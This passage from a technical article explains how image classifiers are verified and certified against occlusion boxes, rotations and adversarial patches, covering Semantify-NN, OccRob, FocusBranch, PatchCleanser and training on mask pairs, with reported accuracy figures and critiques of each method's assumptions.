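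*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) uses this direct approach for occlusion. Its system, Semantify-NN, tries every position and side length of a square on small pictures, which took 0.14 to 1.28 seconds on average. The average reported size limit is about 11 pixels for MNIST digits and about 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 pictures. These limits may be too high, because the tests appear to consider only one random wrong label per picture.

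Rotations can't all be checked one by one, because an angle can take infinitely many values. A network that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong at an angle in between. The grid of 775 rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used is therefore a very thorough search, but it doesn't prove that no harmful rotation or shift remains.

### Proving many configurations safe at once

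For continuous changes such as rotation, Semantify-NN adds layers in front of the classifier that apply the change. The combined network takes the angle as input, and the picture becomes part of its fixed weights. Given a range of angles, a verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label by bounding every nonlinear function in the network with one straight line above it and another below. If all these lower bounds are positive, no angle in the range causes an error. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the straight lines may have been too loose.

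Narrower ranges of angles give tighter linear bounds, so Mohapatra and colleagues verified rotations half a degree at a time. For a convolutional network on MNIST, they certified rotations up to 43.3° on average, while a grid search found the first errors at 48.0°. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 10.7° and 30.8°, which leaves a wide range of angles undecided.

*OccRob* does something similar for boxes. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, let the box lie between pixels, so its position is also continuous. Their extra layers compute each new pixel value $x'_{ij}$ from the original value $x_{ij}$ and the box's colour $c$:

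$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + s_{ij}\,(c - x_{ij}), \qquad s_{ij} = \max(0,\; r_i + q_j - 1)$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of row $i$ that falls within the box's height, $q_j$ is the share of column $j$ that falls within its width, and $s_{ij}$ is the share of pixel $(i,j)$ that the box covers. In their example, the pixels in the top row of a picture have brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and those in the bottom row have 0.55 and 0.72. A black box the size of one pixel, placed at the top right, turns 0.6 into 0. If the box slides down by half a pixel, it covers half of each pixel on the right, and their brightness drops to 0.3 and 0.36.

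The formula uses only sums and the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, as do the classifier's units. An existing solver, Marabou, can therefore treat the box and the classifier as one network. It either finds a box position that produces a wrong label or proves that none exists. Each unit can be on or off, and in the worst case the number of combinations to check doubles with every added unit, so the method works only on small networks. Guo and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 units on MNIST and German traffic signs.

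With a plain 5 by 5 box, verification took 113 seconds on average for a medium MNIST network and 265 seconds for a large one. A box aligned to whole pixels has 576 positions on an MNIST digit, and a program could try them all in under a second. The solver is therefore worth using only when the box can lie between pixels or the values of the covered pixels can vary.

*OccRob* also handles covers in which each pixel can change separately by a limited amount. On a 600-unit MNIST network, the solver found a harmful 5 by 5 cover for 5 of 30 digits when pixels could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for 22 when they could change by up to 0.4. At 0.4, 7.3% of the solver's runs reached the time limit. Each of the other 8 digits is proved safe only if all of its runs finished, and is otherwise undecided.

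Guo and colleagues also state that the problem is NP-complete even for plain boxes, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the problem is a special case of an NP-complete one, and special cases can be easy. The problem is certainly easy with one colour and whole-pixel positions. The claim may still be true for boxes that can lie between pixels.

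Colour is easier to handle in binarized networks, whose units output only +1 or −1. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) fixes the box's position and lets its colour $c$ vary. The input to unit $k$ in the first layer is then a linear function of the colour, $m_k c + q_k$, so the unit switches at most once, at $c = -q_k/m_k$. No unit changes its output between neighbouring switching points, so one test covers every colour in that interval. With 1,000 units in the first layer, about 2,000 runs per position can test every switching point and every interval. (The published algorithm tests the switching points and one colour below the lowest, which can miss an interval if a unit keeps its old output at its switching point and changes only above it.) If every covered pixel can have its own value, the problem becomes NP-complete.

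These proofs cover one picture at a time. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) ask how confident a network must be for a given change never to alter its answer on any picture, with confidence measured as the lead of the top label's score over the next. In one test, they looked for the lead above which a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre of the image would never make a small MNIST network change a "2" to a "3". Their program found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit. Sampling gave an estimate about three times too low, which would have led users to trust the network at confidence levels where it can still fail. The exact threshold may be stricter than necessary, though, because it also covers meaningless noise images.

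The newest verifiers can handle far more combinations, but still only on small images. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who can change any five pixels of a 28 by 28 image to any value, which gives about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels. Its verifier tries to prove large families of sets safe together and splits a family only when the proof fails. It settled 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier method. All 13 networks were for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10. Checking an ImageNet classifier against boxes of any content requires a different approach.

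### Certification by masks

That approach changes how the classifier is used so that its final answer is easier to prove correct. It relies on the fact that once a plain mask completely hides a harmful patch, the patch's pixels cannot influence the network.

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) detects patch attacks by sliding a mask over the picture. To protect MNIST digits from a 5 by 5 patch, it places a 7 by 7 mask at each of 484 positions and classifies every masked picture. Wherever the patch is, a block of nine neighbouring mask positions hides it completely, and a good classifier should give the right label for all nine. The program raises an alarm if all nine positions in one block give the same label and all nine in another block give a different one. It doesn't recover the correct label, so an attacker can still stop the system from answering.

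*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) recovers the label by masking the image twice. The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch of width $p$ and masks spaced $s$ pixels apart, a mask width of $p+s-1$ is enough.

For example, suppose an image is a strip of ten pixels, numbered 0 to 9, and the patch is two pixels wide. If the masks start three pixels apart, each must be four pixels wide so that one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. Mask A covers pixels 0 to 3, B covers 3 to 6 and C covers 6 to 9, so any two neighbouring pixels fall within one mask.

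To certify the strip, the program classifies the clean version, whose correct label is "goldfinch", under masks A, B, C, A+B, A+C and B+C. Suppose the answer is "goldfinch" all six times. An attacker then puts a patch on pixels 4 and 5. Mask B hides the patch, so the masked picture is the same as before the attack, and the network must still answer "goldfinch". Under A alone or C alone, the patch is visible, and the network may answer "toaster".

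Because the three answers differ, the program examines each label that disagrees with the majority. It keeps the mask that gave that label, adds every other mask in turn, and accepts the label only if the classifier gives it every time. "Goldfinch" passes because mask B already hides the patch, and every pair of masks that includes B gave "goldfinch" on the clean strip.

A wrong answer can't get through in any other way:

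- The masks can't all agree on "toaster", because B gives "goldfinch".
- If "toaster" is the minority answer, it fails the second round, because adding B hides the patch and brings back "goldfinch".
- The program falls back on the majority answer only if no minority answer passes. If the majority were wrong, "goldfinch" would be a minority answer and would pass.

The same argument works for a two-dimensional picture. Xiang and colleagues normally use 36 masks, which makes 666 combinations of one or two. If the classifier gives the right label under all 666, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer, whatever its position, colour or pattern. This takes far fewer runs than trying just one plain box in all 37,249 positions. But the test can fail even if no harmful patch exists, because two masks hide more of the picture than the patch would. For a 32 by 32 patch, each mask is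 64 pixels wide, and two can hide 16% of the picture.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer defended by *PatchCleanser* labelled 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy, the share of labelled test pictures that pass the certification test, was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. The defence increased the time to classify one picture from 0.017 seconds to about 0.67. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls *PatchCleanser* the state of the art for pictures with one label and extends it to pictures with several.

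A further experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows how a certificate differs from a failed search. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with optimised patches. The defended classifier's accuracy was 77.2% under a short attack at one random location and 69.9% under a longer attack at ten locations. No attack within the assumed limits can push accuracy below the certified 63.6%.

### Retraining with a guarantee attached

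A picture is certified only if the network recognises it under every pair of masks, so training on covered pictures should help. Xiang and colleagues place two squares at random on every training picture. This raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10.

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced the random squares with a search for the worst pair of masks. Trying all 666 combinations for every training picture would take too long, so they try the 36 masks singly, keep the one with the highest loss, and then look for the worst second mask to add. This takes 71 runs per picture, or about 26 in a version that starts with larger masks. On ImageNet, certified accuracy against a patch covering 3% of the picture rose from 58.1% with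 random squares to 62.3%. The method is worst-case augmentation with plain boxes, and each certified picture has a proof of robustness. Part of the gain may come from using the same masks in training and testing, which was not done with the random squares.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (November 2026) applied the idea to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Signs are difficult because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. With a small network trained in the ordinary way, a mask near the border caused about 3% errors, but each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test passed, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden.

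They trained on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks. Half of the time, they drew one of the two masks from the 16 nearest the centre. The table gives results for 2,000 test signs and a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The last column shows results for optimised patches at random locations.

| Network and training | Ordinary signs, with defence | Certified | Signs with a patch, with defence |
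|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask pairs | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask pairs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, but the gain in certified accuracy is far too large to be chance. It may not have come from the defence's own masks, though, because their baseline was trained without covered pictures, while the usual *PatchCleanser* recipe includes random squares. Xiang and colleagues found that random squares alone raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% on photographs of house numbers, where a mask can also hide a digit. A network trained on random squares would therefore be the right baseline for the traffic signs. The mask pairs were also picked at random rather than for the harm they do, so the study doesn't test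 whether searching helps.

Saxena and colleagues don't report how many speed-limit signs passed after retraining. This matters because a network that names the limit correctly with all the digits hidden must be using other cues in the picture, which may not be reliable on other roads.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to the whole procedure with two rounds of masking, so a developer who trains on mask pairs but deploys the network alone to save time has no guarantee.

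The guarantee also applies only to labelled pictures, because the test needs the correct answer. For new, unlabelled pictures, certified accuracy only estimates how often the guarantee would hold. Like ordinary test accuracy, this estimate is less reliable for pictures from another source.

The guarantee holds only if the patch fits inside one mask and leaves every other pixel unchanged. Even a small object in front of a camera can break this assumption by casting a shadow or changing the exposure of the whole image. The developer must also choose a maximum patch size in advance, and certified accuracy drops quickly as patches get larger. On ImageNet, it was 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112.

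Some pictures can't pass at any useful patch size because the masks hide the whole object. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was higher for larger objects and varied widely between classes. All the test pictures of hamsters passed, but only 4% of the pictures of screens did.

Other shapes require more masks. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues combined masks of six shapes. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone. For two square patches of 1% each, the classifier must give the right label under every combination of up to four masks, and certified accuracy was 45.8%. Three boxes, as in the 2016 face experiment, would require combinations of up to six masks. With 36 masks to choose from, checking every combination would take about 2.4 million runs per picture, and six masks together could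 hide more than a third of the face even if each box covered only 1%.
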